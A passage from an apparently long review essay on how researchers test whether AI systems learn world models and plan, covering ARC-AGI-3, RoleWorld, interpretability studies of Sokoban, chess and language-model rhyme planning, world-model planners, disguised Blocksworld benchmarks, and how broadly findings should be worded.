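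Onoda and colleagues then used WARC to guide a simple program that explores games by seeking new situations. On ARC-AGI-3's scale of 0 to 100, measured over the first 1,000 actions, the explorer scored 0.15 alone and 0.46 with WARC. With a perfect world model it scored only 1.39, and in five of the 25 games it never finished a level. The explorer had no information about the goal, so exact predictions of every action's effect were of little use. This is the best evidence that a score near zero on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor indication of whether a system has learned a game's dynamics.

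### Familiar objects with unfamiliar roles

Prior knowledge can mislead a system as well as help it. In MARS, a survival game described in text, seven variants keep the usual objects but change the terrain, the dangers or what the player needs for each task. Cows may attack, and stone may yield diamonds. An agent that has already learned the usual rules about cows and stone will apply them where they no longer hold.

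*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the rules to roles instead of objects. A language model uses the ordinary version of the game to write a set of roles, such as a source that gives a material to anyone with the right tool, and rules for how things in those roles interact. These roles and rules then stay fixed. In a changed world, the agent has to work out which object fills which role, what each object yields and which tool it requires. It keeps several hypotheses and updates its belief in them after each action. If a tree yields iron instead of wood, the agent revises only the tree's yield, but if the outcome is of a different kind, it also reconsiders the tree's role.

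When Qwen3-8B, a small language model, chose the actions, RoleWorld earned an average reward of 6.5 across the seven variants. WorldCoder, which also learned only in the ordinary game but writes its model as a program, earned 2.5. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna chose the actions, RoleWorld earned 8.1. The best alternative earned 6.8, although it had practiced for five episodes in each changed world.

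Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version of RoleWorld | Average reward, seven variants | Reward when only task requirements change |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and details both fixed | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Only details can change | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Both can change | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Both can change, with a hand-written planner | 12.2 | 8.3 |

Reassigning roles was essential when task requirements changed and less important elsewhere. The last row shows, as the perfect world model in ARC-AGI-3 did, that results also depend on how a system chooses actions. It uses the same knowledge and updating method as the row above, but a better method of choosing actions nearly doubled the average reward.

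RoleWorld can adapt only to changes that its existing roles can describe. Stone that yields diamonds is one such change, because it is a new pairing of an object with a familiar kind of behavior. An object that behaved unlike anything in the ordinary game would need a new role, which the agent cannot create after it leaves that game.

### Rules that people find natural

The designers of these tests choose rules that people can discover. ARC-AGI-3 relies only on what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. A game that too few testers could finish went back to its developer. Ying and colleagues defend this kind of restriction because they want systems that can adapt to the human world and because it allows comparison with people.

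The restriction also means that these tests favor a learner that shares people's assumptions. A rule that swapped the left and right keys after every prime-numbered move would take a few lines of code, but few people would find it, so it would never appear in the benchmark. Some environments that people care about, such as the chemistry of a cell, do not follow rules that people find natural, so high scores on these games are weak evidence about how quickly a system would learn them.

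ARC-AGI-3 also contains very little chance, and the screen shows almost the entire state. It mainly hides the rules, and an agent can often work out a rule from a single observation. Noise makes learning much slower. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem knows that its hearing is correct either 70% or 85% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. If the true figure is 70%, and the agent can later check each sound against the tiger's real location, it needs about 40 sounds on average to become 95% sure. An agent that learns well from one clear example could be bad at this. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, with their fixed mechanics and goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world. AutumnBench includes 17 worlds with random events, but Warrier and colleagues' newest result on it is for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March and is a poor guide to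 what current models can do.

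## When a system can be said to plan

The counting agent in the tiger problem seems to plan. It accepts the penalty for listening a second time before it opens a door, as if it had worked out that the extra information was worth it. But it only checks whether its counter has reached two, because Kaelbling and colleagues did the planning earlier, when they solved the problem. It is also natural to say that GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in ARC-AGI-3, since it finished most levels in fewer moves than people needed, but behavior that looks planned is not enough to show that the system planned it.

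### Three claims

Someone who says that a system plans may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A system for which only the claims up to this one hold |
|---|---|---|
| Its behavior looks planned | Valid sequences of actions that reach distant goals in new cases | The tiger counter |
| It has a model that could support planning | Correct predictions for actions it would not choose itself | A driver with a good simulator who never uses it to try out alternatives |
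| It compares predicted outcomes and acts on the comparison | A change to a prediction that changes the choice to match | None |

A success rate is weak evidence even for the first claim, because a system can break a rule on the way to the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked every action in 1,800 runs against a formal description of the task. It used older language models such as GPT-4o, so its scores are a poor guide to current ability. But 10 of its 50 tasks had no solution, which is a useful test for any system. A system that compares outcomes can sometimes find that nothing reaches the goal, whereas one that imitates plans will tend to produce another plan. The models correctly identified impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts.

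A policy trained on planned behavior can satisfy only the first claim. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on computed shortest routes for taxis. It could find such routes itself but often failed after a single detour. A system that compared routes from its current position would have found another one.

The second claim concerns what a model makes possible, so the same model can belong to a system that plans and to one that doesn't. DreamerV3, for example, normally picks its actions with a policy network, and its learned reward predictor is specific to the task it trained on. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, changed the predictor to use only a few readable properties, such as the agent's coordinates. One can then change the goal and run a tree search through the learned model without further training. This works only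 if the environment's dynamics stay the same and the model reads the properties correctly. The theorem that one can extract a transition model from a competent agent's choices also supports only the second claim, since it doesn't show that the agent uses the model.

### Routes inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards, with no separate world model. In the game, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's recurrent network does three rounds of computation before each move. The paper counts the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

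The researchers first trained linear probes on the agent's activations for each square. Some predicted whether the agent would next step onto the square, and from which direction. Others predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in an episode, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

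The researchers then edited the routes. They built levels with a short and a long route to the goal, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a single arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| What they edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
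|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. They are therefore better evidence of planning than edits that specified every step.

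Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of an episode, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. A reactive network that has already finished its calculation gains nothing from more computation on the same board, but a search can use the time to extend its routes or replace bad ones. With the extra time, the agent solved additional levels, and the routes decoded by the probes came to match its later actions more closely. Extra time could also help a network that just needs longer to pass information across the board, so the benefit alone wouldn't prove much. It is more convincing when the probes also show routes growing and changing.

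The study gives strong evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates and compares them. The evidence for evaluation consists mostly of examples in which the agent replaced one route with a better one, and the edits changed the routes themselves, not the agent's estimate of where a route would lead. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

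### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but the study tested the network without the search. The network learns to match how often the search visits each move, so it is a policy trained on planned behavior, but it could still have become purely reactive.

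In one of the chess puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Across their puzzles, replacing the activations for the third move's destination square had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, and trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

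The roughly 22,500 test puzzles were selected from 900,000 because Leela's network solved them and a weaker network did not. The results therefore show that the network looks ahead in some hard positions with one best line, not that it usually chooses its moves this way. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and examines several alternative lines, but these signs varied greatly with the position.

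The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted each layer's activations into a choice of move and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was apparently still working. The last layers had replaced sharp moves, often sacrifices, with safer ones. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

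In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. A program that compared those two estimates would have played the right move. The network therefore had the information needed to choose correctly between the two moves, but its choice did not follow from that information. The puzzles were selected because the network failed them, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary play.

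### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but a good rhyme or a grammatical sentence may depend on a word that comes later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They argue that reading the later word from the model's activations is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the next several numbers of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan.

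The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model must write "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models studied closely, the smallest always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features that represented the later word made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

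Rhymes require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and editing this representation changed both the last word and the words that led up to it. The Qwen-3 models also often identified a rhyme early, but seldom adjusted the rest of the line to fit it.

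*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes alone would have been misleading. In the largest models of three families, linear probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

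A model that meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions may still not satisfy the third claim. A target word that shapes the words before it is a goal with steps leading to it, but the experiments don't show that the model compared possible endings. The experiments also used models much weaker than today's best, which write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may explicitly compare options, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a written rationale need not reflect the computation behind the answer. One could check this by changing a predicted consequence in the text and seeing whether the model's later choice changes to match.

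### Explicit planners that fail

Some systems meet the third claim by design. Their program generates sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with a learned model, compares the predictions, and carries out the best sequence. Researchers don't need a probe to find the comparison, but these systems can still be bad at reaching distant goals.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners of this kind with a simulated robot arm on 16 Meta-World benchmark tasks, which took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. The planner predicted five steps ahead and chose the actions whose predicted results came closest to a target image. To find out whether prediction errors caused failures, the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% for targets five steps ahead to 41% for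 targets 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, success at 20 steps was 40%.

The problem is how the planner scores its options. Suppose the office robot has to reach a desk on the other side of a wall, and the nearest door is ten meters away in the wrong direction. If the robot can predict only five meters of movement, every route towards the door scores worse than standing against the wall. Better predictions would not help. In the robot arm's case, a prediction network 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend the distance over which the planner could rank actions reliably.

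Imagining further ahead helped, and so did closer targets.

| Steps imagined | New observation after each step | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Completed task | 23% |
| 5 | Yes | Completed task | 30% |
| 30 | No | Completed task | 36% |
| 30 | Yes | Completed task | 52% |
| 5 | Yes | Subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The rows with 30 steps use six times as much computation as those with five. With equal computation, the planner reached 47% when it predicted 30 steps ahead. The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, so the expert had already solved much of the long-range problem. The planner did need its learned model to use them. In an earlier comparison, the same planner with subgoals and an untrained prediction network succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes.

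The search method can also limit performance. Planners like this one usually start with random action sequences and repeatedly adjust them around the best so far, so they rarely try a detour that looks worse at first. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) instead uses a tree search, which keeps many partial routes open. Using the same learned model, a real robot solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems with tree search and 23 with the usual methods. On ten problems where it had to go around the block before pushing, it solved nine instead of five. Ten problems are too few to measure the advantage, but the result fits Alrasheed and colleagues' explanation.

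A system that plans with a good model can still fail at a long task because it looks too few steps ahead, scores its options badly or explores the wrong ones. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence that the system lacks a good model, or even that it doesn't plan.

### Blocksworld in disguise

For several years, the best-known evidence that language models could not plan came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld problems. The group also created Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the problems and rules but renames the actions and facts. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the versions,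 including one that uses random strings as names.

| Solver, no worked example in the prompt | Ordinary words | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A classical planner uses only the rules, so new names make no difference to it. If a language model's score collapses when only the names change, its success must have depended on the names, perhaps because it was adapting similar plans from its training text, which Valmeekam and colleagues call "approximate retrieval". That dependence doesn't rule out planning, because familiar words might help a model keep track of the rules while it compares outcomes. The group partly tested this possibility by giving GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary words. Its score on the mystery version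 rose only to 10%, so unfamiliar words were not the whole problem.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems. As that share rose from none to all, a language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Every optimal plan stayed the same, so the change in vocabulary must have caused the fall.

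The original conclusion no longer holds for some newer models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without special help, solved an average of about 97% of the problems across four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised delivery task. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the same datasets without the paper's system of planning agents, so the ability varies between models.

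Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. PlanBench's usual Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while theirs have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, checked every plan with a program, and gave the models no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

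| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never recognized the other four. With the disguise, it lost seven tasks in each set, out of 104 in the recognized domains and 141 in the others. If its success had depended on recognizing the domains, disguise should have hurt it more in the ones it never recognized. By the group's own test, this model's success no longer depends much on names.

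### Whether success is enough

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that whether language models can plan "is settling". The case for accepting success as sufficient for planning is fairly strong. The tasks were new, a program verified every step, and some plans had more than 200 steps. No stored collection of plans could cover so many possibilities. People also credit chess players with planning without examining their brains. And an internal comparison does not guarantee useful behavior, as the robot-arm planners show.

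A long valid plan can come from a simple procedure. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, and each move takes two actions, so a problem with 477 blocks needs no more than about 1,900 actions. This method doesn't require comparing outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used it, according to its written reasoning. Sokoban has no such simple procedure, and the model solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks with ordinary names, fewer than any of the three classical planners. Those 15 solutions are probably better evidence of planning than its perfect score in Spanner, a repetitive domain. Defenders of the behavioral standard can reply that choosing a suitable procedure for an unfamiliar, disguised domain requires some thought about consequences.

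Hanna and Ameisen would not say that a system plans until there is causal evidence. Their caution is justified for claims about what happens inside a network, since the rhyme experiments found a readable plan that the model didn't use, and the chess experiments found a correct line that the model didn't follow. But their standard is too strict for every use of the word "plan". Someone who only wants valid plans for delivery trucks can rely on tests with similar deliveries and a program that checks the results.

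The distinction matters most when consequences change. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening a door at a lead of two loses about 20 points on average. An agent that compares outcomes and knows the new penalty will keep listening, while the counting agent will still open the door. A tester can make such changes without looking inside a system, but correct choices alone would not show whether an agent works out each new threshold or learned them all during training.

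## How broadly a finding should be worded

Researchers can agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about how to describe the result. Someone who has read an Othello board from a network's activations could write that a probe recovered the board, that the network has a world model of Othello, or that it understands the game. People who favor narrow wording don't want to credit a system with an ability that nobody tested, while others reply that narrow wording can be too cautious, because a system may have an ability that a test failed to bring out.

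### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the trait or ability it is named after.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark has construct validity as a measure of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum, in a Sesame Street book, that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Grover walks through some oddly chosen rooms, then opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

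One example Raji and colleagues give is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Its developers chose the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, largely on practical grounds such as licensing. A model that does well on every GLUE task can generalize across those tasks, but Raji and colleagues deny that this amounts to understanding language in general. They don't think adding tasks would solve the problem, and they recommend using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks.

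In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues advise developers to state what a benchmark covers and what it leaves out, and to separately test any other skill the task requires.

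Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, suggests asking what kinds of question a world model should be able to answer, how easily the system can get those answers from it, and how far it would help the system adapt to new situations. A network that updates its Othello board with many local rules may do very well on the first two criteria for ordinary games, but Mitchell doubts that it could easily adapt to a 10 by 10 board.

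Mitchell's earlier essay, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, illustrates the first question with a range of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table has answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. You would need a simulator to find out how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. People use "world model" for most of this range.

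The horse Clever Hans shows that a success can pass an obvious check and still be misleading. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was absent. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, because he was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. Hans had generalized to new questioners without learning arithmetic, much as a network can generalize to held-out instances without learning what its success suggests.

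### Whether a world model amounts to understanding

Evidence that a system has a world model may not justify saying that it understands its world. Gupta and Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* (2025) that tracking states and the rules by which they change falls short of human-level understanding. One of their examples is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, you set up 641 dominoes in a row and tip the first. This sets off loops of dominoes that test for divisors, and a certain stretch falls only if a loop finds one.

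Suppose someone asks why a domino in that stretch never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, we can answer that its neighbor never fell, and neither did the neighbor's neighbor. A much better answer is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would supply this answer.

The better answer is also more useful, because someone who knows it can predict that the domino will stay up for 643, which is also prime, and that a machine with a completely different layout will give the same result. A model that only tracks dominoes would have to simulate each case from the beginning.

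One reply is to count "641 is prime" as one of the model's states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if any abstraction can be a state, no failure could count against the world-model account of understanding. This is a good objection to adding states after a failure, but it is weaker when the state is named in advance, because a researcher could then probe a network for primality on new numbers, edit the representation the probe finds, and check whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change.

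Gupta and Pruthi's case supports wording a finding more narrowly, because evidence that a network tracks the dominoes is not evidence that it has grasped why they fall as they do. Saying that the network "understands" requires separate evidence. Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that AI systems can't understand anything.

### Performance and competence

The case for broader wording starts from a distinction between performance, what a system does in a test, and competence, the underlying ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies watching a puppet show look longer at objects that float without support, which suggests they expect objects to fall. They may drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

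Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three ways in which a competent model can fail:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. A language model may give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet answer wrongly when asked which sentence is better.
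- The model may have too little computation, for example if it has to answer without writing out any steps.
- Another process in the network may interfere. Some small networks have learned a general method for addition while memorized answers still disrupt their output.

Interference also explains why the taxi network trained on random walks failed tests despite its faithful map of Manhattan.

Comparisons with people can also underrate machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people often excuse human errors as slips while treating a model's errors as proof that it lacks the ability.

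This distinction is risky because any failure can be blamed on conditions that weren't ideal. Anyone who offers that explanation has to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. Firestone describes a test of this kind with a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught Nim sign language, but he still failed to learn its grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability.

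In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve 480 simple grid puzzles and state the rule behind each. Accuracy overstated how well OpenAI's o3 grasped the intended ideas when it received the grids as numbers, and understated it when it received them as images. With numbers, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. With images, it solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

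The comparison with people is imperfect because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers. They also tested models from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of current ability. An unintended rule is also not necessarily worse, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method is less general just because people don't use it. But some of the unintended rules do seem less general. One sorted shapes by the numbers that represented their colors, so it could give a different answer if someone reassigned the numbers.

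### One model or many shortcuts

Defenders of broader wording also point to the variety of a system's successes. If a network can predict, answer questions and find routes in the same environment, a single model of that environment would explain all three abilities, whereas shortcuts would require a separate explanation for each. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to calling language models "just" look-up tables or pattern matchers, because there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world.

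This argument is convincing against a look-up table, which couldn't hold enough answers for most environments, but less so against a large collection of rules. Mitchell suggests that people form compact models because their memory and processing speed are limited, while a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. Quanta Magazine similarly reports that a language model can perform well using heuristics if it has enough of them. The argument is therefore stronger for small networks, and for successes that nobody trained the network to achieve.

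Underrating a system can also cause practical harm. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that kept only its written notes. A company that saw only that score might release such a model without safeguards it needs. Overrating a system can cause harm too, for instance if someone sends a robot into a building where its navigation fails. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision, so these risks can't justify a general preference for broad or narrow wording.

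### One maze result at three strengths

Suppose researchers train a network on loop-free mazes of 15 by 15 cells, all from a single generator. An agent starts in one corner and receives random commands to move north, south, east or west. The network receives each command and a view of which sides of the agent's cell have walls, and it learns to predict the next view. It never receives the agent's position, which is the hidden state. The researchers then test it on 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, with 50 commands in each. In 950 of the mazes, a linear probe reads the correct cell from the network's activations after every command.

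The probe was right after all 50 commands in 95% of mazes. "The network tracks the hidden state 95% of the time" would be a poor summary of this result, because it doesn't say 95% of what. If the probe were right after 95% of individual commands, with independent errors, it would get through all 50 in only about 8% of mazes. The actual result corresponds to about a 0.1% chance of a first error at each command. If that rate held, 81% of mazes would still be free of errors after 200 commands, but the researchers haven't tested this.

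They could describe the result in at least three ways.

| Claim | Support from the result | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network keeps track of the agent's position in mazes from this generator | Strong for short walks | Whether the network uses the encoded position |
| The network has a model of each maze's layout | Weak | Correct predictions about walls it can no longer see |
| The network can model new environments in general | Almost none | Success with other rules and other kinds of environment |

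The first claim holds up against a simple baseline that only adds up the commands. In a maze without loops, about half of all random commands run into a wall, so this baseline would soon have the wrong position. The network must be taking the walls into account. To test whether the network uses the position it encodes, the researchers could change that position to another cell the agent has visited and check whether the predicted view changes to match.

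The second claim is broader than it seems. To track the position, the network only needs to move it one cell if the side in the direction of the command is open, and otherwise leave it unchanged. This rule uses only the current view, so the network could forget each wall as soon as the agent has passed it. Li and colleagues might still call its record of the position a world model, so the claim in the table mentions the layout instead.

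A better test would hide the views while the agent wanders back through cells it has already visited. The network could then track the agent's position correctly only if it remembered where the walls were. It would need some training with hidden views first, or it might fail just because the blank input was unfamiliar.

The third claim would remain weak even if the network succeeded with a second maze generator, because the same rule works in any grid maze with visible walls. It would be more informative to make the floor slippery, so that commands sometimes failed for no visible reason. The network would then have to infer from the next view whether the agent had moved. Success on that test would still support a claim only about mazes, and none of these tests would show that the network plans.

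### What a limited claim states

A properly limited claim about this network might read:

> The network learned to predict views in loop-free 15-by-15-cell mazes from one generator. The agent then followed 50 random commands from a corner of each of 1,000 new mazes from that generator. In 950 of them, a linear probe could read the agent's cell from the network's activations after every command. The experiment did not cover longer walks, purposeful routes, mazes with loops, slippery floors or other generators. It also did not test whether the network uses the encoded position.

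A finding should specify the environments, the task, the horizon and the kinds of change covered, and whether anyone tested if the network uses its learned model internally. It should also specify where the claim stops applying, because a claim about a local world model is hard to assess without that boundary. The horizon matters because 50 random commands usually leave the agent within ten cells of its starting corner, since half of them fail and the rest often cancel out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the far side of the maze. The source of the commands matters too, since the taxi networks trained on shortest routes did well until someone changed how the taxi chose its turns.

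Researchers who word a finding narrowly can still propose a broader explanation. They could add that the network probably applies the rule about open sides, and that if so, it should also keep track of the position in mazes with loops. Readers would then know which part is a finding, which is a hypothesis, and what result would count against the hypothesis.

A negative finding needs the same limits. Suppose the researchers try larger mazes and much longer walks, and the probe is wrong whenever the agent goes beyond the fifteenth row. If the probe learned to choose among the original 225 cells, it has no label for any cell beyond them and would fail even if the network tracked the agent's position perfectly. Its failure therefore wouldn't show that the network can't track positions outside the area it was trained on. The researchers could instead train a probe to read the row and column as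 numbers, which can go past 15. Until they do, they can say only that the original probe fails beyond the fifteenth row.
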